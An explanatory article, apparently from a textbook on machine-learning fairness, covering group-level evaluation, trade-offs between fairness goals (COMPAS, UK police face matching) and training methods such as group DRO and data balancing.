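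Which variable to adjust for depends on how the data came about, so Pfohl and colleagues ask teams to state their causal assumptions. In the example, blood pressure affects the disease, whereas with an X-ray the disease affects the image. If the disease looks the same on X-rays in both groups but is more common in one, a model that does not use group membership will have the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, but its precision will differ. The team should then adjust for who has the disease.

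A team can also test whether the inputs contain everything relevant by adding group membership to the model. If they do, its predictions should not improve. When Pfohl and colleagues added race and ethnicity to models trained on US census data, predictions of income improved only slightly, but predictions of who had public health insurance improved for nearly every group. Differences in the inputs also did not generally explain the gaps between groups for insurance.

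A model can still be at fault when a performance gap between groups has been explained. Earlier research found that models detect pneumothorax better in one sex than the other, even when men and women were equally represented in training. Olesen and colleagues traced much of this gap to chest drains. In one collection, 23% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of women, so a model that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men. When the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant. But the breakdown by sex had still revealed a real fault, because the model relied on drains, which endangers untreated patients of either sex. Pfohl and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, which cannot distinguish a difficult mix of cases from a model that handles those cases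 badly.

The sample can also hide a gap between groups or create a false one. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones, and each of two groups has 100 severe and 100 mild cases. Its recall is 77.5% in both groups. The second group has poor access to care, so all of its severe cases reach the hospital but only 20 of its mild ones do. On hospital data, recall in that group is (95 + 12) / 120, or 89%, and the model appears to work better for that group. If the model were actually worse for this group, the same effect could make the results look equal. Reweighting helps only if the team knows how patients came to be in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that without this knowledge, both the ordinary breakdown by group and their alternatives to it can mislead.

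An audit based on a wrong assumption may fail without any visible sign. *KAISEN* tests an audit on artificial patient data, where the true cause of each gap is known. One step of the audit is meant to distinguish gaps caused by inputs that stand in for group membership from gaps caused by faulty labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of stand-in inputs, it identified the cause in none of the 48 cases, and nothing in its output revealed the error.

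## How can a team choose when its goals conflict?

Once a team has measured how well each candidate model serves each group, it may find that no candidate is best for every group. Suppose a product serves two groups and the team has four candidates.

| | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Average with equal weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 70% |
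| Model B | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Model C | 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 70% |
| Model D | 80% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The team can discard D without debate because B is more accurate for both groups. The other three are Pareto-optimal, meaning no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Switching between A, B and C always raises accuracy for one group and lowers it for the other.

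A model can be Pareto-optimal and still serve one group badly. A model with 96% accuracy for the first group and 10% for the second would qualify, because no other model on the list reaches 96% for the first group. Which models are Pareto-optimal also depends on which goals the team counts. If speed mattered and D ran twice as fast as the others, D would be Pareto-optimal too. Pareto-optimality helps a team shorten its list, but to choose from the remaining models, the team must judge for which group mistakes matter most.

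### Four ways to choose

The most familiar way is a weighted sum. The team gives the first group a weight w between 0 and 1, gives the second group 1 − w, and adds up the weighted accuracies:

- Model A scores 95w + 70(1 − w) = 70 + 25w.
- Model B scores 82 whatever the weight.
- Model C scores 70w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 25w.

A beats B whenever w is above 0.48, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.52. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B never wins. On a graph with one group's accuracy on each axis, B lies just below the straight line between A and C, and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. If B were 83% accurate for both groups, it would win, but only for weights between 0.48 and 0.52.

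Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the groups' accuracies, with each group's share of the cases as its weight. Choosing a model by any weighted sum means judging that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another at a fixed rate. This is easiest to defend when the same people gain and lose. If the "groups" are clear and blurred photos and every user uploads both, each user's loss on one kind is offset by a gain on the other. But if the groups are speakers of two dialects, speakers of one get worse results so that speakers of the other can get better ones.

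A team can instead maximise one goal and set minimum levels for the rest, as Ng does with his satisficing metrics. If the team requires at least 80% accuracy for each group and then maximises the average, it chooses B. With a minimum of 70%, A and C tie for first, and with a minimum of 85%, no model qualifies. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can select any Pareto-optimal model, given suitable minimums.

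Under this method, nothing can compensate for a group's result below the minimum, but a weak group gets no priority once it reaches the minimum. This can produce odd choices when results are close to the minimum. If the minimum is 80%, a model that scores 99% for one group and 79.9% for another fails, while a model that scores 81% and 80% passes. The method works best when the minimum has a basis outside the test, such as a legal requirement or the accuracy of the people whose work the model would take over. A team that sets the minimum after seeing the results can adjust it to select whichever model it likes.

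Another rule is to pick the model with the best worst case. The lowest accuracies of A, B and C are 70%, 82% and 70%, so B wins clearly. The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, although Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and not about products. It gives the worst-served group absolute priority. A team that follows it strictly would choose B over a model at 99% and 81%, giving up 17 points for one group to gain a single point for the other. If one group's cases are inherently hard, that group alone decides every comparison. If the group is also small, much of the decision may come down to noise. (Training a model for the worst case, as opposed to choosing one, can also harm the better-served groups.)

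Finally, the team can show the Pareto-optimal models to a named person or body, who chooses one and records why. That person can consider facts missing from the figures, for instance that the second group has no other product to use. The record also lets others challenge the judgement. Someone who picks A over B, for example, has decided that gaining 13 points for the first group is worth losing 12 for the second. But a decision-maker may be inconsistent or accountable to only one of the groups, and deciding who has the right to choose is itself a value judgement. A team also can't convene a committee for dozens of experiments a week, so this approach suits releases better than daily development.

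Before applying any of these rules, the team should check whether it has to choose a single model. If it knows which group each user belongs to, it can use A for the first group and C for the second, and both get 95%. The law may forbid this, as US lending law does for race. If the team doesn't know users' groups, it could pick A or C at random for each case, which would give both groups an expected accuracy of 82.5%, slightly better than B. That might be acceptable for labelling photos, but a lender would struggle to explain to an applicant why the decision depended on chance.

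### Fairness goals that exclude one another

Different definitions of fairness can also conflict. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, the tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white did reoffend.

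Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explained why both sides could be right about the figures. She used an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of a group who are positive cases. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision, and FNR is the false negative rate, or miss rate. The identity follows from counting. A group of N people has pN positive cases, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag, it raises (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N negative cases gives the false positive rate.

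Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 200 |
| Positive cases detected | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Negative cases in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second, although the model has the same precision and miss rate in both. Suppose the team wants a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. If it keeps the miss rate at 20%, precision in the first group has to rise to 94% (400 of 425 flags), which requires a better model. If it keeps precision at 80%, the model can detect only 100 of the first group's 500 positive cases. The team could also equalise the false positive rates at 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people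 in the second group, but that would help nobody.

In the Broward County data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had a precision of 61% and a miss rate of 38% for both groups, its false positive rates would have been 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with the roughly 21 points ProPublica found. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour.

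Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are positive cases. The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

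The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of positive cases and y the average score of negative cases, both the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y)

Only p can differ between the groups. If it does, the equation can hold for both only when 1 − x + y is zero, which makes y = 0 and x = 1. The model must then score every negative case 0% and every positive case 100%.

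A team has to decide which kind of equality matters most for its product. Equal precision means a flag is equally reliable for every group, which is important to a doctor or judge who acts on it. An equal false positive rate means innocent or healthy people face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their group.

### How large the conflicts are

These proofs rule out exact equality, but the unavoidable gaps can be small. If the base rates in the table were 20% and 15%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 3.5%. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that many models can satisfy supposedly incompatible fairness goals if a team accepts small differences between groups. Its experiments found such models on five real data sets.

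Estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer range from almost none to a good deal. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found losses at the low end in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people, including one that tries to keep pupils from dropping out of school. A model ranks everyone by need, and the programme serves those at the top of the list. The researchers adjusted the cut-off for each group so that the list included about the same share of each group's people in need. This made the lists much fairer with almost no loss of precision.

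Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found a larger trade-off in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, which used the Broward County data to compare rules that each detained the same number of defendants before trial. They estimated that, compared with a rule that considered only public safety, requiring equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and requiring equal false positive rates would increase it by 7%.

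The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People just above and just below a cut-off have similar scores, so swapping a few of them has little effect on overall performance, and a few swaps may be enough to equalise recall on a short list. Equalising detention rates takes many more swaps if the groups differ in measured risk. Both studies also set a different cut-off for each group, which may be illegal in fields such as lending. A team cannot know in advance how much of one goal it must give up to meet another, but it can usually find out by measuring its candidate models, as researchers did for the face-matching software that UK police use.

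### Face matching by the UK police

Police in the UK can search for an unknown suspect in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software compares it with the custody photographs and returns those with a similarity score above a set threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. The Home Office supplies the software, which comes from the company Cognitec.

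In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not. The database had about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The second column of the table shows how often the software returned the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns show how often it returned somebody when the person was absent, which is always a false match.

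| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
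| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. By ethnicity, it was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was also higher for women than for men (3.8% against 1.5%), and higher for people under 42 than for older people. The differences by sex, by age, and between white people and each of the other two ethnic groups were statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black people was not. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, so the margin of error on their 9.9% is about five points either way. The rate for white women corresponds to roughly one false match, so any ratio between the rates for Black and white women is very unreliable.

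A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, since that person may become a suspect. The laboratory found that this is usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted picture. It also estimated the results if the people in the submitted pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of searches with a false match would fall from 34% to 13%, because most people arrested are white men. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but would be 9% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the results, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29%.

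Every threshold in the table is Pareto-optimal for finding the right person and avoiding false matches, because a lower threshold always finds more of the right people but produces more false matches. If half of all searches are for someone in the database, and a missed match is as bad as a false match, 0.85 has the lowest weighted sum of the two errors among the five thresholds. If a missed match is instead more than about 1.6 times as bad, 0.80 is better. This weighted sum ignores who suffers the false matches. With a limit of 2% on false matches in every group, the police would have to choose 0.85 or 0.90. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 would lower the share of right people returned by 1.6 percentage points.

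At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software now returned the right person more often for some groups than for others: in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

### The raised threshold and its reversal

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers heard of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs had heard in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

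After the council raised the threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effects of bias by race, age and gender, but said it also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

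The complaint is understandable because a possible match can be the only lead in a serious case, and out of every 100 searches, 42 no longer gave the police a name to follow up. But the share of searches with a possible match is a poor measure of effectiveness, because it counts false matches as well as correct ones. The published figures don't show how many of the 42 lost matches were correct. The higher threshold saved officers work and spared innocent people if most were false, but the police lost many real suspects if most were correct.

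The laboratory's results cannot settle the question either. Even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the correct matches in the test, but this doesn't show that most of the lost leads were false, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. A blurred security camera image can give a correct match a much lower score. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so every search has more chances of a false match. The police could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many had led to the right person.

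The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below.

### What the police and the Home Office say

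The main official defence is that people check every result. The Home Office treats a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator has to compare the faces, an investigating officer has to review the match, and the police have to find other evidence before they act. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place, and the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of them. The department described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said the searches help police identify suspects faster and can identify missing or dead people when other methods fail.

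There was some evidence for this defence. According to the council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database as of November 2025. This is limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match, and a force that does not record its searches may never connect a mistaken arrest to a search. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

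The council was clearly identified as the decision-maker, but outsiders had no opportunity to challenge its choice. The Home Office published the test results only in December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that her office had not heard earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Some of the elected officials who oversee police forces were also critical. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote of "a concerning in-built bias".

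### A better algorithm

A team whose goals conflict can also look for a model that improves on both. The Home Office has bought replacement software from the company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same pictures. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec), the software returned the right person in all 3,513 searches and produced no false matches. On this test, it beats the old software at every threshold, and the two goals no longer conflict.

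The conflict may reappear when the software is in use. Outside that range of thresholds, the new software also treated groups differently. At a threshold of 7,727, it returned the right person for 95.3% of the pictures of Black men and 90.2% of those of Black women. At 2,010, false matches were more common among people under 42 than among older people. Poor images can shift the scores, so at a threshold that works perfectly on good photographs, the software may miss people in blurred ones, and the police could again feel pressure to lower the threshold. A perfect result on 401 volunteers also does not rule out errors that a larger test would find.

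Updating the software might have been a quicker remedy for the police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. An independent test of the newer version could have checked that claim.

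In December 2025, the Home Office planned to try out the Idemia software in early 2026. In November 2026, it said forces could adopt it from 2027, more than two years after the police chiefs learned of the bias.

### The inspection and the planned law

The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, gives the main findings of the inspectorate's November 2026 report. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without enough other evidence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors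 also found that users had submitted blurred images or images with several faces.

These findings weaken the argument for keeping the lower threshold, because the police and the Home Office relied on human checks to make up for the bias. The checks probably catch many false matches, and the inspectors said the worst failures were few. But if officers reject 95% of false matches in every group, a group with ten times as many false matches will still have ten times as many people wrongly under investigation.

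CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-matching software, cites the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the higher threshold and 56% before that threshold was introduced. The article also reports that forces did not always record their searches. Without records, neither the police nor a person under suspicion can easily find out whether a false match started an investigation.

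Ben Russell, who leads the police chiefs' work on face recognition, responded that the police were committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

The government had announced a new law a week before the inspectorate's report. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog and compulsory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court to stop the force from using the technology. The government will also write a legally binding code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

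Compulsory testing would make it harder to keep a known bias from regulators, but someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and how many leads the police should give up to narrow it. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans. He also listed several questions that the government had yet to answer, including who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable.

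## Does training for the worst-served group work?

A team that picks the candidate with the best worst case can only choose among models it has already trained. If all of them serve the same group badly, it has to train differently. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

minimise over models: (sum of the losses on all n examples) / n

Training for the worst-served group replaces that average with the largest of the groups' own averages:

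minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The system in the earlier example has to give everyone the same number, when the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. If the first group makes up 90% of users, ordinary training produces 0.8, with a squared-distance loss of 0.04 for the larger group and 3.24 for the smaller. Training for the worst-served group produces 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1 and raises the average loss from 0.36 to 1. Real models can give different people different answers, so the average loss often rises much less.

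In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a practical way to train neural networks for this objective. "Distributionally robust" means that the average loss cannot exceed the largest group loss, whatever the mix of groups.

### One update

Group DRO gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each update has three steps:

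1. Pick a group at random, take an example from it and compute the model's loss on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

With four groups, each weight might start at 0.25. If the loss is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the update multiplies the chosen group's weight by e^0.2, or 1.22. After rescaling, that weight is 0.289 and the other three are 0.237 each. If the loss had been 0.1, the weight would have risen only to 0.252. Over many updates, groups with high losses gain weight and influence the model more. Training takes about as long as usual. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished model does not need a user's group as input.

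Fixed weights would be simpler, but they may not produce the model with the best worst case. Sagawa and colleagues show that sometimes no set of fixed weights would produce it, just as no weighted sum would select model B in the four-candidate example.

### Results, and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets with known spurious correlations. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can often classify a bird by its background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common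 in the contradictions, so a model may rely on them.

Each combination of a correct answer and a misleading feature is a group. The table lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws equally often from every group.

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
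| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Because the groups differ greatly in size, it can still add more mistakes than it prevents. In 20,000 photographs with CelebA's mix of people, about 170 would show blond men. Group DRO would make about 70 fewer mistakes on them and about 470 more on everyone else.

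Group DRO gave much weaker results with the usual training settings. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, and on MultiNLI it was less than a percentage point higher than with ordinary training. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so even the largest group loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. But the CelebA network misclassified most new pictures of blond men.

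The remedy was strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One method penalises large weights, the numbers a network learns during training. Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual on the two image data sets. Another method, stopping training early, also worked on MultiNLI, where the penalty did not help.

Regularisation alone does not protect the worst-served group. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO but 37.8% for ordinary training. Once a network can no longer fit every example, the objective determines which errors remain, and ordinary training leaves them in the small groups.

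Small groups also tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a number the team chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, with 3,498 images. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

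### Simpler methods

A team may not need a new training objective to improve accuracy for the worst-served group. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) removed examples from the larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained as usual. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it did not have to learn to recognise shapes from those 224 images.

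Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.8% with the reduced data and 80.5% with group DRO across four data sets (the three above and a collection of online comments). Group DRO's lead over the reduced data came entirely from MultiNLI. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with the reduced data and 39 minutes with group DRO, so balancing the data is a sensible first step.

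Another simple method is to train a whole network normally, then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. The last layer turns the features the network has computed into an answer. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this method with others on 12 data sets, training more than 10,000 models. In their main comparison, the methods were given no group labels, so they balanced the possible answers (such as "blond" and "not blond") instead of the groups. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for retraining the last layer.

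The averages hide large differences between datasets. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on the CheXpert chest X-rays, but lowered it from 68.6% to 67.1% on MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection.

The type of problem explains much of this. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where some answers were rare. In the first case, the network had probably learned to recognise both the bird and the background, and the last layer relied too much on the background. Where certain kinds of people or pictures were rare, balancing the data for the last layer did not help, and balancing it for the earlier layers added about a point. Neither method helped with kinds of pictures missing from the training data.

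### Choosing the final model

A team using these methods still has to choose the training settings and when to stop, and it can lose the benefit if it chooses by average accuracy. On CelebA, group DRO with the usual settings had an average accuracy of 94.7%, but its accuracy on blond men, the worst-served group, was 41.1%. With the strong penalty, its average accuracy was 93.5% and its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%. A team choosing between these two models by average accuracy would pick the first.

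Idrissi and colleagues measured this effect by choosing models in two ways. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four data sets.

| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Larger groups reduced | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Choosing by worst-group accuracy added 10 to 16 points, while switching from ordinary training to group DRO added 7 or 8. Ordinary training with this selection rule beat group DRO without it. The rule may also explain why ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA in the study by Idrissi and colleagues but 47.8% in the one by Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy.

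Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels. The development set is usually much smaller than the training set, and in CelebA it has 19,867 images, about an eighth as many. A team with a limited labelling budget should therefore label the development set first, although its smallest groups may contain too few cases for a reliable comparison.

Yang and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that needs no group labels. They recorded each model's results throughout training, applied different rules for when to stop, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of the best possible stopping point. Across six data sets, worst-group accuracy fell short of the best by an average of 15.0 points when they stopped at the highest average accuracy, but by only 1.8 points when they stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever answer the model gets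 right least often.

Choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy works well when the weak group belongs to a neglected class, such as blond men among the few blond people in CelebA. It can fail when the weakness is spread across classes. Suppose a model that classifies people as sick or healthy is correct for 95% of men and 85% of women in both classes. If each class has equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90% in both. It would be chosen over a model that is 89% accurate for everyone, even though women would get worse results. On a set of cat and dog pictures, choosing by worst-class accuracy was hardly better than choosing by average accuracy, with a loss of 1.5 points compared with 1.9.

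Selecting by worst-group accuracy can also make other measures worse. If sick women are one of the groups, that group's accuracy is the model's recall for women. A model can raise this recall by flagging more patients, which also produces more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their least precise class. A hospital would therefore need to check precision as well as worst-group accuracy.

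Harder data sets make selection more difficult and the trade-offs larger. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested eight methods on several image data sets. On one with four classes and 16 groups, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%. A method that used group labels only from the development set reached 68.7% worst-group accuracy and 83.9% average accuracy. They warn that a bad choice of settings can reduce worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even within a carefully chosen range.

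### Groups nobody named

Group DRO protects only the groups on its list, because the loss for each group is still an average over that group's members. If a hospital lists men and women as the groups, the model can still fail on patients without a chest drain, as long as it does well enough on the other patients of each sex.

When the weak group is unknown, a team can train a model briefly, treat its mistakes as a stand-in for that group, and train again with those examples repeated. This method, called Just Train Twice, averaged 74.1% worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, barely more than the 73.5% of ordinary training. Its advantage was larger on the 16-group collection, at 55.8% against 29.3%, but it was still well behind methods that used group labels. A team could also list the groups that a discovery program finds.

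*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for groups while training the model. In one version, a small network uses attributes such as age and sex to assign each person partly to several groups. A separate network for each group makes predictions without using those attributes directly, and the system combines the predictions. Training minimises a weighted mix of the average loss and the largest group loss. Liu and colleagues found that giving the largest group loss 5% to 10% of the weight worked well. They report better results for the worst-served group on three real data sets, with little reduction in overall accuracy. The method can find combinations of recorded attributes that nobody thought to list, but an attribute missing from the data remains a problem.

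### Fairness at a new hospital

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. They used group DRO, balanced sampling and methods that remove demographic information from a network's features. For each disease, they compared the share of cases the models missed in different groups.

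On the Boston images, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and one of the methods that remove demographic information could close this gap with little change in overall AUC.

The researchers then looked at 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute. In all of them, models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness carried over much less reliably. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were positively but weakly related.

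One model was trained on Stanford images to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease. On those images, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital buying a model therefore needs results from its own patients. If a developer has no data from the new hospital, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing, among models with a good AUC, the one whose internal features are least useful for predicting patients' demographics. They measured this by training a simple classifier to predict attributes such as race from the features. Across 42 tests, this rule led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The strength of the evidence is hard to judge because one reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, is far too small for a rank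 test on 42 results and probably comes from comparing 1,000 resampled averages.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close without anyone getting better results. If a model is 95% accurate for one group and 70% for another, lowering the 95% to 70% closes the gap. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods cause this "levelling down". They blame what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". A team that measures fairness only by how performance is distributed between groups can only aim to change that distribution. They find that the field does not measure and report what is needed to justify making some people worse off, and propose focusing on the harms people suffer.

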